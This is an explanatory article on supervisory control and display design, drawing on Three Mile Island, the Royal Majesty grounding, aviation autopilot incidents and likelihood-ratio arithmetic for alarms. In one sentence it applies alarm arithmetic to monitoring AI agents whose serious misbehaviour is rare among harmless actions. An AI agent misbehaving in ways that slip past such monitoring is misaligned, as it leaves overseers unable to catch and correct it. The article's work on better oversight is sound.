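# Human-automation interfaces and what their displays tell a supervisor

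## Supervisors, automation and displays

A human-automation interface is the set of displays and controls a person uses to oversee a machine or program that does work people would otherwise do. This person, the supervisor, monitors the automation and may direct, correct or stop it. A display is anything that carries information from the automation to the supervisor. It can be a lamp on a panel or an AI agent's summary of its own work. Each item on a display, such as a number, a lit lamp or a ticked box, is a reading. Pilots and power-plant operators spend much of their time checking readings because the processes they are responsible for are too large or too far away to watch directly.

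Engineers call the arrangement supervisory control, a term that Thomas Sheridan, an engineer and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to establish. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the name to an analogy with human staff. A supervisor of people gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results. Automation can take the staff's place. In the strict definition, the person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it now and then and receives information from it. The computer itself closes the control loop, repeatedly comparing the state of the process with the target and correcting the difference under the person's blanket permission. A looser definition also includes computers that only condense data for display, or that work out the detailed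 actions behind a command without checking the result. The two kinds of system can look the same to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer and may not know whether anything at a lower level is checking the outcome.

Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example of a supervisor is a lift operator who notices a passenger about to step in and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing. The lift operator can see the passenger, but most supervisors have no such direct view. They repeat five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor what it does, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience to plan better. The last three steps depend on the information the supervisor gets back. Ideally, Sheridan and Hennessy write, a system would provide only the information that suits a particular decision, put it in the most understandable form, alert the supervisor to conditions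 that may need attention, and suggest courses of action or at least show their likely results. They add that the supervisor's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the automation seems, whatever its real merits. A supervisor who distrusts a sound system may waste hours checking its low-level functions.

### From the process to the judgement

Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a chapter on military command, reproduce Sheridan's 1992 diagram of the loop. Commands travel from the supervisor through controls, computer and actuators to the task, and information travels back through sensors, computer and displays. The return half makes a chain:

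world → sensor → processing → display → judgement

Information can be lost at any step between a process and its supervisor, starting with measurement. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, writes X for the true state of a process and Y for the measured state. Only Y reaches the supervisor, and sometimes an important variable isn't measured at all. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, no instrument showed the level of coolant in the reactor core.

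Processing also loses information. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, complains of instruments that each sound a buzzer at one fixed threshold. Such a buzzer reduces a slow trend to "on" or "off", and a panel full of them produces mostly noise. A supervisor may also miss a correct reading that is in plain sight on the display, or notice and understand it but still not know how it bears on the decision at hand. A reading's task-relevant meaning is what it lets the supervisor conclude about that decision, and an accurate reading may have none.

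Norman cites Shoshana Zuboff's description of a modern paper mill, where operators used to roam the floor, smelling, hearing and feeling the process. They now sit above it in a soundproof, air-conditioned glass room, with meters that do not give them the same information.

### Norman's case for feedback

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued in his paper that poor feedback caused the accidents that people in the 1980s commonly blamed on too much automation. His most detailed example comes from a voluntary report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, dated February 1987.

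On a three-engined aircraft that had levelled off at 35,000 feet, the autopilot was compensating for a fuel imbalance that the crew had not yet recognised. The second officer was feeding all three engines from tank 2, but the gauge for tank 3 was falling. He mentioned this, though he did not know the reason. The captain sent him to the cabin to look at the wing through a window, and meanwhile noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. The captain told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot and check, and the aircraft tended to roll. The second officer returned and reported a large amount of fuel streaming off the wing. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

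An autopilot flies by moving the same controls that pilots use, so all three crew members could have seen the wheel slowly turning. Neither pilot noticed it until after the second officer mentioned the fuel. Norman later took part in an informal repeat in a 727 simulator at NASA's Ames centre, where the second officer again missed the wheel, even though he had read the report of the original incident. One informal run is weak evidence, but it fits Norman's view that the information was technically available and nothing drew anyone's attention to it.

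Norman bases his general argument on a thought experiment in which the captain hands the flying to the first officer instead of the autopilot. For the captain, the flying is automated either way. But a first officer who had to turn the wheel further and further to hold course would probably mention it, and the crew would start looking for the cause. The autopilot makes the same corrections without alerting the crew until it reaches its limit. Norman also cites a 1979 crash on Cape Cod that involved no automation. During a low approach, the first officer made repeated calls and got no answer because the captain was incapacitated and possibly already dead. The captain, who was also president of the airline, rarely answered calls, so his silence did not alert the first officer.

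The Cape Cod case supports Norman's claim that the problem can occur without automation. It also slightly weakens his thought experiment, because it shows that a human colleague can be as uninformative as an autopilot. Norman hoped to test the thought experiment formally but had not done so at the time of writing.

Norman's remaining aviation case is less clear-cut than he makes it. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated until it could no longer hold the aircraft, which then rolled into a dive of more than 31,000 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman describes the crew as unaware of the developing problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board's finding, reproduced in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747SP-09 N4522V, Tuesday 19 February 1985*, has a different emphasis: the captain was preoccupied with the malfunction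 and failed to monitor his flight instruments properly, and his over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. He knew about the engine but missed the state of the aircraft, which his instruments showed. The facts of the accident do not settle whether to blame the captain for not looking or the design for giving him no reason to look.

Norman thinks designers leave out feedback partly from insensitivity, but mainly because the automation does not need it. An engineer told to build a device that keeps an aircraft level has finished when the aircraft stays level. Norman acknowledges that the remedy is hard. Any competent programmer could write a monitor for excessive wheel movement or for fuel loss from the wrong tank, but nobody in 1989 knew how to build automation that would notice the next, slightly different anomaly and mention it as a colleague would, without giving unwanted advice.

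### The person left to watch

Better feedback would not solve the problem that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers who consider human operators unreliable automate everything they can. The operator still has to do whatever the designers cannot work out how to automate, and to monitor the rest. The operator therefore has to take over when something has gone wrong, after months of monitoring in which they will have lost much of the ability to do so.

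Manual skill is the first thing a supervisor loses. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Someone who has only monitored for a long time may have become inexperienced again. If the process then starts to oscillate, they cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction. A supervisor who takes over in an emergency also lacks knowledge of the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

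Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automation may also "camouflage" a failure by correcting against it, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. The fuel leak was masked in this way, and the crew reported it four years after Bainbridge described the mechanism.

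A computer that follows fully specified rules can weigh more variables, faster, than any person, so the operator cannot verify its decisions one by one as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear whose judgement should decide what is acceptable, and Bainbridge calls the operator's monitoring task impossible.

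Norman said he agreed with such analyses but drew the opposite conclusion, that the automation was not yet powerful enough. Bainbridge's position is closer to his than this suggests, because she also wanted automation that monitors its own variables for unusual movements and fails obviously. But feedback can correct only the operator's understanding of the present state. For lost skill, she recommended practice, either a short period of manual control in every shift or time on a simulator. She also observed that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may need the most investment in training.

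### The gulf of evaluation

Bainbridge's operator needs time to work out what the readings mean, and the display affects how long that takes. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, use the term "gulf of evaluation" for the gap between a system's output and what its user wants to know. Part of this gulf is semantic distance, the amount of reasoning needed to translate the display's terms into those of the user's question.

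Their example is a water tank. The user wants to control how fast the water rises, and the only meter shows the current level. To get the rate r, the user has to read the level h at two times t and work out

r = (h₂ − h₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

If the meter reads 40 cm at noon and 43 cm two minutes later, the water is rising at 1.5 cm a minute. The arithmetic is easy, but the user has to remember the first reading, note the time, and repeat the calculation whenever the inflow changes. A second display shows the rate directly. Both displays may be accurate, but the second is much closer to the question of how fast the water is rising. For someone who only wants to know how full the tank is, the first is closer. Semantic distance depends on both the display and the question, so nobody can judge a display without knowing what its user wants to find out.

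Practice makes the distance harder to notice but does not reduce it. Hutchins and colleagues describe an expert user of the text editor vi who thinks of deleting a word, finds that his fingers have typed "dw", and asks how anything could be more direct. He has learnt to cross the distance quickly, but a beginner still faces all of it. Experienced users' satisfaction with a display is therefore weak evidence that it is good.

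Shortening the distance also has drawbacks. A display built around one question is awkward for any other, as Hutchins and colleagues concede. Bainbridge speculated about another drawback. Research on memory suggested that people best retain what they have had to process for its meaning, so an operator whose display presents everything already interpreted may learn little about how the plant works, and may lack that knowledge when the plant does something new.

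Researchers use the term situation awareness for the understanding a supervisor should reach. The standard account, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* credits to the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. At the tank, these are seeing 43 cm on the meter, understanding that water is coming in faster than the drain can carry it away, and foreseeing when the tank will overflow. A supervisor can have the first without the others, and a display of bare numbers leaves the supervisor to work out the other two. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, names attention and working memory as critical limits on doing so. Researchers debate how closely situation awareness goes with performance, as Cummings and colleagues note. A supervisor might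 foresee the overflow exactly but be unable to prevent it because there is no valve to close.

### Three kinds of judgement

What counts as comprehension depends on the judgement that the supervisor has to make. Take a thermostat in a living room that reads 19°C.

The measured state (Sheridan's Y) may not match the true state (his X). For example, the sensor may hang above a radiator while the air around the sofa is at 16°C. A second thermometer on the sofa can show whether they match.

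If the sofa really is at 16°C, someone may have left a window open, or the boiler may have failed. The reading is the same in both cases, and more thermometers of the same kind around the sofa would only confirm that it is cold there. To find the cause, someone has to shut the window and wait, or go and look at the boiler. Sheridan cites William Rouse's observation that people searching for faults look for evidence that confirms their guess and pay little attention to evidence that would rule it out, so a display for this kind of judgement has to help distinguish between possible causes.

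Then someone repairs the boiler and the whole room reaches 19°C, but that may not be warm enough for the grandmother who sits there in the evening. The reading is accurate and its cause is known, but somebody still has to ask her whether she is comfortable. Her comfort is a subjective criterion, which means that whether it is met depends on a person's values, preferences, experience or professional judgement, so no instrument alone can settle it. The temperature is only a proxy for her comfort, a measured quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

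Long before anyone supervised an AI system, engineers found that operators often do not know what they want until they have seen what they can get. Sheridan lists "discovering how things work" and "determining what is wanted" as separate mental activities of a supervisor. The mathematics of control assumes an objective function, a formula that scores every possible outcome and sets how much of one good is worth giving up for another. Real operators rarely if ever have one, and with real people and real processes, Sheridan writes, "to talk of optimal control is mostly nonsense". Operators do have a sense of better and worse in situations they have thought about.

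A rule can make this last kind of judgement look like the first. If a tenancy agreement requires 18°C, anyone with a thermometer can check whether the landlord has complied. But whoever chose 18°C had to decide what was warm enough, and the grandmother may disagree.

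## Starting from the judgement and tracing each reading to its source

It is safer for a designer to start by listing what the supervisor has to judge, then trace each reading to its source to see whether it bears on that judgement. A designer who starts from the available sensors will display whatever they measure, and may find out only later whether the display helps anyone make a decision.

### Listing the judgements

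Each entry in the list gives a judgement, the facts that would change it, and the time the supervisor has to make it. Including only facts that would change the judgement keeps the list short. For example, someone checking why the living room is cold needs to know whether the boiler is firing, but doesn't need the room temperature to a second decimal place.

Endsley's method for drawing up such a list is goal-directed task analysis. She argues in *Determining SA Requirements* that designers cannot support situation awareness until they know what it means in the domain they are designing for. She and Debra Jones wrote working instructions for the method, which Hoffman (2005) published in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*.

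The analyst draws a chart with the supervisor's overall goal at the top. For an army operations officer, that goal is to plan and execute the mission. Three to six main goals usually sit below it, each with its own sub-goals. Under each sub-goal the analyst lists the decisions it requires, and under each decision the information needed to make it. The analyst sorts this information by Endsley's three levels: what the supervisor must perceive, understand and foresee.

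Jones and Endsley do not count performing a task as a goal, because tasks change with the equipment. Pilots navigate very differently in automated and manual cockpits, but in both they need to know where the aircraft is and how far it has strayed from its course. For the same reason, the chart lists the information a supervisor would ideally have, even if no existing instrument can supply it. An analyst who listed only what current sensors provide would never discover that something important was missing.

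They also require each decision to be written as a question that the officer must combine several facts to answer. "How will enemy courses of action affect friendly objectives?" qualifies. "Does the commander have all the information needed on enemy courses of action?" does not, because "yes" or "no" would answer it. A question that asks for only one fact belongs one level lower, among the information needs.

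Most of the content comes from interviews. The analyst first reads the manuals, then talks to experts one at a time, preferably with a second interviewer and for no more than two hours. Experts often name raw data, such as altitude, so the analyst asks what they use it for. A pilot, for example, compares altitude with the assigned altitude and the height of the terrain. If an expert names something broad, such as the enemy's strengths, the analyst asks what they would need to know to judge them. The analyst shows part of the draft to the next expert, revises it and repeats this, commonly for three to ten sessions. Then a larger group looks for gaps, and the analyst watches experienced people at work. If they look for information that is not on the chart, the analyst finds out why. Haffaci (2021) applied the method to ship pilots.

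Jones and Endsley concede that the result depends a good deal on the judgement of the analyst and the experts. The chart also does not rank the goals, since priorities change with the situation. It has no timeline either, so the designer has to add the time available for each decision. If a supervisor needs ten minutes to work out the answer from a display, the display does not help with a decision due in two minutes.

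The worst accidents tend to involve decisions that experts have never faced or imagined, and so cannot describe in an interview. An analyst should therefore read the incident records of similar systems as well as interview the people who run them.

### The lamp at Three Mile Island

Once the list is made, the designer asks what physically produces each reading, and whether the reading would be different if the answer to the supervisor's question were different. The standard example of a reading that fails this test is a lamp in the control room of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

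At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The steam generators normally carry heat away from the reactor, so the reactor's own cooling water grew hotter and expanded. This raised the pressure in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. A relief valve on top of the tank opened and let steam and water out through a drain pipe. The reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the pumps stopped, and up to that point everything had worked as designed.

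Thirteen seconds into the incident the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close. The intended sequence was:

pressure falls → power to the valve goes off → valve closes → coolant stops escaping

According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the operators concluded from a lamp that a valve had shut. The lamp indicated only whether the electric power that opened the valve was on. The power had gone off, but the valve had stayed open.

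The plant had added the lamp after its relief valve stuck open about a year earlier. The lamp could have revealed a fault in the control circuit, since it would have shown that power was still reaching the valve. But if the valve itself jammed, the lamp looked the same as it would with a working valve. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, an incident summary for chemical engineers, lists the lack of a valve position indicator among the root causes and calls a "command to close" signal "not an adequate proxy".

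The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes the reactor's cooling system lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity. Some of that water left through a second outlet, which the operators had opened because they believed the system held too much.

They believed this because of another reading, the water level in the pressurizer. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The pressurizer level kept rising. The operators had been trained never to let the system fill completely, because they would then have trouble controlling the pressure, so within minutes they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The gauge showed the pressurizer level correctly, but less than six minutes into the accident the water in the reactor had begun to boil, and the steam pushed water up into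 the pressurizer, raising its level while the reactor was losing coolant. In normal operation a full pressurizer means a full system, so the operators used the pressurizer level to judge how much water was in the whole system. No instrument showed the level in the core.

In goal-directed task analysis, "Is the relief valve shut?" is an information need, because a single fact answers it. The decision it supports would be something like "How is water leaving the reactor, and how fast must we replace it?" To make that decision, the crew needed to perceive the valve's position and the flow in its drain pipe, understand whether more water was leaving than entering, and predict when the top of the fuel would be uncovered. They had less than two hours, since some fuel rods had ruptured by about 6 a.m. A designer who had written this down would have had a reason to ask for a flow meter and seen that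 a lamp showing power to the valve met none of these needs.

### The readings that disagreed

Several other readings pointed to an open valve. The operators had an explanation for some and did not recognise the significance of others.

| Reading | What the operators made of it |
|---|---|
| Drain-pipe temperature well above the 200°F that an emergency procedure gave as the sign of an open valve | The valve had been leaking slightly anyway, and had just opened, so the pipe would be hot |
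| Low pressure together with a high pressurizer level | Too much water going in |
| 4:11: alarm for high water in the sump, the pit that collects leaks in the reactor building | Water of unknown origin; they later stopped the sump pumps so as not to send it outside the building |
| 4:20: neutron count in the core above normal, from steam displacing water | Not recognised |
| Shortly after 5:00: coolant pumps shaking violently, because they were pumping steam as well as water | A danger to the pumps, which they shut down |

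The drain-pipe temperature came closest to showing whether the valve was open. One procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve, and another told the crew to close a backup valve at 130°F. But the pipe had been above 130°F for weeks because of the leak. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, told the President's Commission that he had seen about 198°F in the logs and could remember readings just over 200°F. He recalled temperatures of around 230°F on the morning of the accident, which he attributed to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. The recorded temperatures reached 285°F. His explanation was reasonable for the first few minutes but became less so the longer the pipe stayed hot, and nothing on the display drew attention to the fact that it wasn't cooling.

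Low pressure and a high pressurizer level had also occurred together in September 1977, when a relief valve of the same type stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators interfered with the emergency pumps in the same way, but the reactor was at only 9% power, and they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes and came to no harm. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memorandum that the outcome at full power could be much worse. Nobody passed clear instructions on to the Three Mile Island crew, who later described their accident as a combination of events they had never met in operation or in training. An analysis based on interviews with that crew might well have omitted a stuck relief valve.

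The operators at Three Mile Island finally closed the backup valve at 6:22. It is still unclear whose idea this was. Shortly after 6:00, a representative of the manufacturer had asked over the telephone whether the valve was shut. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, testified once that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested closing it, and another time that the crew could think of nothing else to do. Neither account suggests that anyone worked out from the display that the relief valve was open.

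The lamp was only one cause of the accident. The President's Commission gave more weight to poor training, confusing procedures and unheeded warnings, and it concluded that the accident would have remained a minor inconvenience if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. They could have done that without knowing anything about the valve.

### How much a reading can change a judgement

The question "Would it look different if the answer were different?" has an exact form. The likelihood ratio of a reading is

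likelihood ratio = P(reading if the claim is true) / P(reading if the claim is false)

where P stands for probability. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the supervisor multiplies the odds on the claim before the reading by this ratio to get the odds after it:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds as they were.

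Suppose that a relief valve sticks open on 2% of the occasions when it should close (all numbers here are invented). A lamp that shows the command sent to the valve reads "closed" 99% of the time, whether or not the valve has shut, because only an electrical fault can change its reading. The likelihood ratio of a "closed" reading for the claim "the valve is stuck open" is therefore 0.99/0.99 = 1, and a supervisor who sees it should still put the risk of a stuck valve at 2%.

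Now replace the lamp with a sensor on the valve itself. It isn't perfect: it reads "closed" for 5% of stuck valves and for 99% of shut ones. The ratio is 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05. The odds of a stuck valve go from 2 in 98 to about 0.1 in 98, so the risk falls from 2% to about 0.1%. The same sum is easier to follow in whole numbers, over 10,000 closings:

| | Stuck valves (200) | Shut valves (9,800) | Stuck valves among all "closed" readings |
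|---|---|---|---|
| Command lamp reads "closed" | 198 | 9,702 | 198 of 9,900, or 2% |
| Position sensor reads "closed" | 10 | 9,702 | 10 of 9,712, or 0.1% |

An "open" reading from the position sensor is even more useful to the supervisor. The sensor gives this reading for 190 stuck valves and 98 shut ones, so the valve is stuck about two times in three. The command lamp reads "open" for 2 stuck valves and 98 shut ones, so the chance that the valve is stuck is again 2%.

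A test of overall accuracy would have missed the problem. The command lamp matches the true state of the valve in 9,704 cases out of 10,000, or 97%, and the position sensor does so in just under 99%. The lamp scores this high only because valves nearly always shut, and a display that always read "closed" would score 98%. A buyer comparing only the lamp's and sensor's overall figures might reasonably choose the cheaper lamp. To find out whether a reading is informative, a tester has to check the cases where the claim is true separately from those where it is false. For a valve, this means holding it open on a test bench, sending the command to close, and seeing whether the display changes.

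The calculation also shows how much the leak matters. Suppose that a stuck valve heats the drain pipe past 200°F in 95% of cases. If the plant keeps its valves tight, and a properly shut valve leaves the pipe that hot only 1% of the time, the ratio is 95 and a hot pipe raises the risk from 2% to 66%. If the valve leaks and has just opened, the pipe might be that hot half the time even when the valve has shut. The ratio is then 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, and the risk rises only to about 4%. The thermometer works equally well in both cases, but the people running the plant had lost most of its value by tolerating the leak.

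### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm is also a reading, and the odds of a fault before it sounds matter just as much. In another invented example, a fault is present in 1 case per 1,000, and the alarm sounds for 99% of faults and for 5% of cases without one. In 100,000 cases there are 100 faults, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. It also sounds in 4,995 of the 99,900 cases without a fault. Of the 5,094 alarms, 99 are true, or about 2%.

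The alarm is quite informative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.05, or about 20, which raises the probability of a fault from 0.1% to about 2%. But a supervisor who responds to every alarm will find nothing wrong about 98 times out of 100, and will probably stop hurrying to the panel. Detecting every fault would hardly help, since only about 2% of alarms would be true even then. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would make about half of all alarms true. The original alarm's silence is very reassuring, because there is only 1 fault in almost 95,000 silent cases.

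The proportion also depends on the situation in which the alarm sounds. If a supervisor already has reason to think there is a 50% chance of a fault, the same alarm raises that probability to 95%. Advice to ignore a given alarm, or always to act on it, therefore makes sense only if it specifies the situation. The same arithmetic applies to alerts about AI agents, whose serious misbehaviour may be rare among many harmless actions.

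At Three Mile Island the operators faced more than 100 alarms early in the accident and could not silence the trivial ones. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," the operator Craig Faust told the President's Commission. Many of the alarms may have correctly indicated the conditions they stood for. But an alarm that sounds after every sudden shutdown, whether or not the valve is stuck, has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so provides no evidence about the valve.

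### A position that stopped coming from satellites

The lamp on the relief valve was misleading from the day it was installed, so one careful check could have exposed it. Other readings pass such a check but later switch to a different source. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes in unusual detail what the displays showed.

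An autopilot steered the ship along a planned track, using positions from a GPS receiver. When the receiver lost the satellite signal, it switched automatically to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's current position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. Errors in the speed make this estimate inaccurate, and wind and current can carry the ship away from the estimated position. The receiver kept outputting a latitude and longitude as before.

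It signalled the change with a series of chirps, like a wristwatch alarm, that lasted one second in all. The letters "SOL" and "DR" then stayed on its 3-by-3.5-inch screen. It also had a switch for setting off an external alarm, but nobody had connected an alarm to it. All the watch officers testified that they had not seen the letters during their watches, although they knew what they meant.

The autopilot's display didn't show the change either. The receiver labelled its data "GP", for a GPS receiver, in both modes, and marked dead-reckoned positions as invalid in a separate field. The autopilot's manufacturer had expected a receiver without satellite data to leave the position blank or stop sending. The two companies had interpreted the same data standard differently, and the autopilot kept using the dead-reckoned positions.

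The autopilot compared the receiver's position with its own dead-reckoned position and sounded a loud alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. But whenever the two agreed, it restarted its calculation from the receiver's latest position. Once the receiver was itself dead reckoning, the autopilot was comparing the results of two nearly identical calculations, which could keep agreeing however far the ship drifted.

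The time of the switch is known because an automatic logger recorded courses from the GPS data. At 12:52 on the first day, less than an hour after departure, it began to record meaningless courses of 197° and 000°. It made one normal entry at 13:09, then recorded only meaningless ones from 13:11 until the ship reached Boston. At about 12:30 the navigator had compared the GPS position with that from Loran-C, a separate system that uses radio stations on land, and found them about a mile apart, as he would have expected. His check was sound when he made it but was out of date within three-quarters of an hour. Over the next 33 hours the ship drifted away from its displayed position at an average of half a knot, too slowly for anyone to feel.

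Experience may have made the officers less suspicious. The satellite signal had failed before, usually for a few minutes. When it did, the map on the radar screen jumped about and the position alarm usually went off. They called this "chopping", and it had become much rarer after the company moved the antenna that February. An officer who had learnt that a GPS failure makes the map jump would take a steady map as a sign that the GPS was working.

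### The objection that operators cross-check

Operators are trained not to rely on a single instrument, so one could fairly object that both crews neglected their training. At Three Mile Island, the operators could have checked the drain-pipe temperature and the water in the sump. The *Royal Majesty* had a Loran-C receiver on the bridge, which showed the correct position after the grounding. The NTSB listed the watch officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause, and also blamed the second officer for failing to act on several cues. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the President's Commission, wrote in a supplementary view that the plant's instruments had enough range for the operators to diagnose the accident, although the control room displayed only part of that range.

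The master of the *Royal Majesty* cross-checked his ship's position, but all four of his confirmations depended on one GPS receiver. He telephoned or visited the bridge repeatedly, looked at the positions plotted on the chart and the ship's place on the radar map, and asked whether his officers had seen the buoys that mark the traffic lanes to Boston. The plotted positions and the ship's place on the map both came from the receiver. The chief officer had identified a radar target as the first buoy because it appeared when and where the GPS track led him to expect it; glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it. The target was probably another buoy, some 15 miles away, that marks the corner of the shoals. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but he told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

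In the valve example, a second reading multiplies the odds again only if it can go wrong separately from the first. Suppose a flow meter in the drain pipe is as reliable as the position sensor and fails independently of it. If both indicate a shut valve, the risk falls from 2% to about 0.005%. If the second display only repeats the sensor's signal, the risk stays at 0.1%, however many screens show it. To know which case applies, a supervisor has to know where each reading comes from. The designer has that information, but the supervisor often doesn't.

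Loran-C was the bridge's only source of position independent of the GPS, and the evidence on its use is confusing. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to reconcile with a GPS error that had reached at least 15 miles by 22:25. The second officer said it was not his practice to use Loran-C to verify the GPS. The autopilot received both positions but used only the one the crew had selected. It did not compare them and could not display them together. A machine could have compared them every second, but the check was left to the officers' discretion, in good weather and with the ship apparently on track.

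Other evidence came from outside the displays. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and later blue and white water dead ahead. Nantucket's radio towers, which have red lights, are not normally visible from the traffic lanes about 30 miles away. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. This is the strongest evidence for blaming the crew, because no display fault prevented him from looking at the chart and asking what the lights were.

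Training can also teach the wrong cross-check. The Three Mile Island operators did compare the lamp with the pressurizer level, the instrument their training had taught them to watch. The level was high, which was consistent with a shut valve and too much water. Pigford himself pointed out that the procedures gave them no step-by-step way to work out the problem from the information in the control room. Cross-checking is worth teaching, but it works only if the designer has provided a second reading with a separate source, put it where the supervisor will compare the two, and made clear what a disagreement means.

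### Faults to check for

A designer who traces each reading to its source can look for five faults in particular.

- **Command shown as state.** The reading comes from an instruction, or from some other early step in a sequence, and people take it as the result. It happened twice at Three Mile Island. Fourteen seconds into the accident an operator noted that the emergency feedwater pumps were running, but a closed valve on each line kept the water from reaching the steam generators for eight minutes. Lights did show the closed valves. A maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The President's Commission found that the delay made no significant difference to the outcome, though it added to the confusion. The test is to block the result, give the command and watch the display.

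- **Stale data.** The reading was true when the sensor took it and may not be now. The computer printer that logged alarms at Three Mile Island ran more than an hour behind events, according to the President's Commission, and jammed at one point. Someone reading the printout would have learnt about a plant that no longer existed. The designer should disconnect the sensor and see whether the display goes blank, shows the age of the reading, or keeps the last value on view as though it were current.

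- **Hidden substitution.** The source changes while the reading looks the same, as on the *Royal Majesty*. For every automatic backup, the designer should switch off the main source and ask someone who does not know about it to say what has changed. Every device further along the chain needs the same test, because the warning may reach the first screen and get no further.

- **Proxy.** The reading is an accurate measurement of something else. The designer should write down what keeps the proxy in step with the quantity that matters, and under what conditions the two come apart. The pressurizer level was a good guide to the amount of coolant until the water boiled, which was also when the operators needed it most. Risk scores in medicine and the courts raise the same difficulty, since they often predict a recorded event that stands in for the harm itself.

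- **Missing quantity.** Nothing measures the fact that the judgement depends on, or the measurement stops where it becomes important. Several instruments at Three Mile Island went off their scales during the accident. On the *Royal Majesty*, the crew normally set the depth alarm to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but after the grounding investigators found it set at 0, a setting for use in port. Its silence over the shoals before the grounding was no evidence of deep water. To find such gaps, the designer compares the display with the list of information needs drawn up at the start. Where no sensor can fill a gap, a display built on a model of the plant may be able to calculate the missing value, and the designer then has to trace what goes into the calculation.

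## Arranging readings so that relations and limits can be seen

A panel with none of the five faults can still be hard to use, because a supervisor often needs to know how readings relate to each other. At Three Mile Island, the pressure gauge and the pressurizer gauge were both right, but only their combined readings indicated an open valve.

Control rooms traditionally had one indicator for each sensor. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, illustrate the problem with this by imagining it used for tying a shoe. The wearer can't see the shoe and must type commands to two robot arms. Fifteen meters show the position of each lace, each arm and the shoe along three axes. The wearer has all the positions but would find it very hard to work out from them whether a knot is forming.

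They compare such a panel to a ruler, which can help find the area of a triangle only if the user knows the formula. They contrast it with a planimeter, which measures area directly. Like the water-tank display that shows only the rate, a planimeter is useful for only one question. This limitation matters less in a control room, where the same people watch the same process for years.

### A tank with a leak

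Suppose that water flows into a tank at 5 litres a second and out at 4 (all numbers here are invented). Water doesn't appear or vanish on its own, so

change in volume = inflow − outflow

and the tank should gain 1 litre a second. If it gains only 0.4, then 0.6 litres a second are going missing.

During a leak, a panel with one indicator per sensor might show an inflow of 5.0 litres per second, an outflow of 4.0 and a volume of 620 litres. These readings look normal because more water is coming in than going out and the volume is rising. To notice the leak, the supervisor has to remember that the volume was 596 litres a minute ago, work out that it should now be 656, and see that 36 litres are missing. Few people would do this unless they already suspected a leak.

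Vicente and Rasmussen instead draw the balance between inflow and outflow. A horizontal bar at the top shows the inflow and one at the bottom shows the outflow. The bars are aligned on the left, and a line joins their right-hand ends. The line is vertical when the flows are equal. If the top bar is longer, the tank should be filling, and if the bottom bar is longer, it should be emptying. Here the inflow is greater by 1 litre a second, so at a scale of 1 cm for each litre a second, the line leans outwards by 1 cm at the top. The supervisor can compare this slope with the movement of the water level beside it.

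A designer could make the comparison easier by adding a second line from the same point at the bottom, whose slope depends on the measured change in volume. The two lines coincide if the tank doesn't leak, whatever the flows are. In the leaking tank, the second line leans by only 0.4 cm, leaving a wedge 0.6 cm wide between them.

| Situation | Inflow | Outflow | Measured change | Width of wedge |
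|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tank, filling | 5.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Leaking tank, filling | 5.0 | 4.0 | +0.4 | 0.6 |
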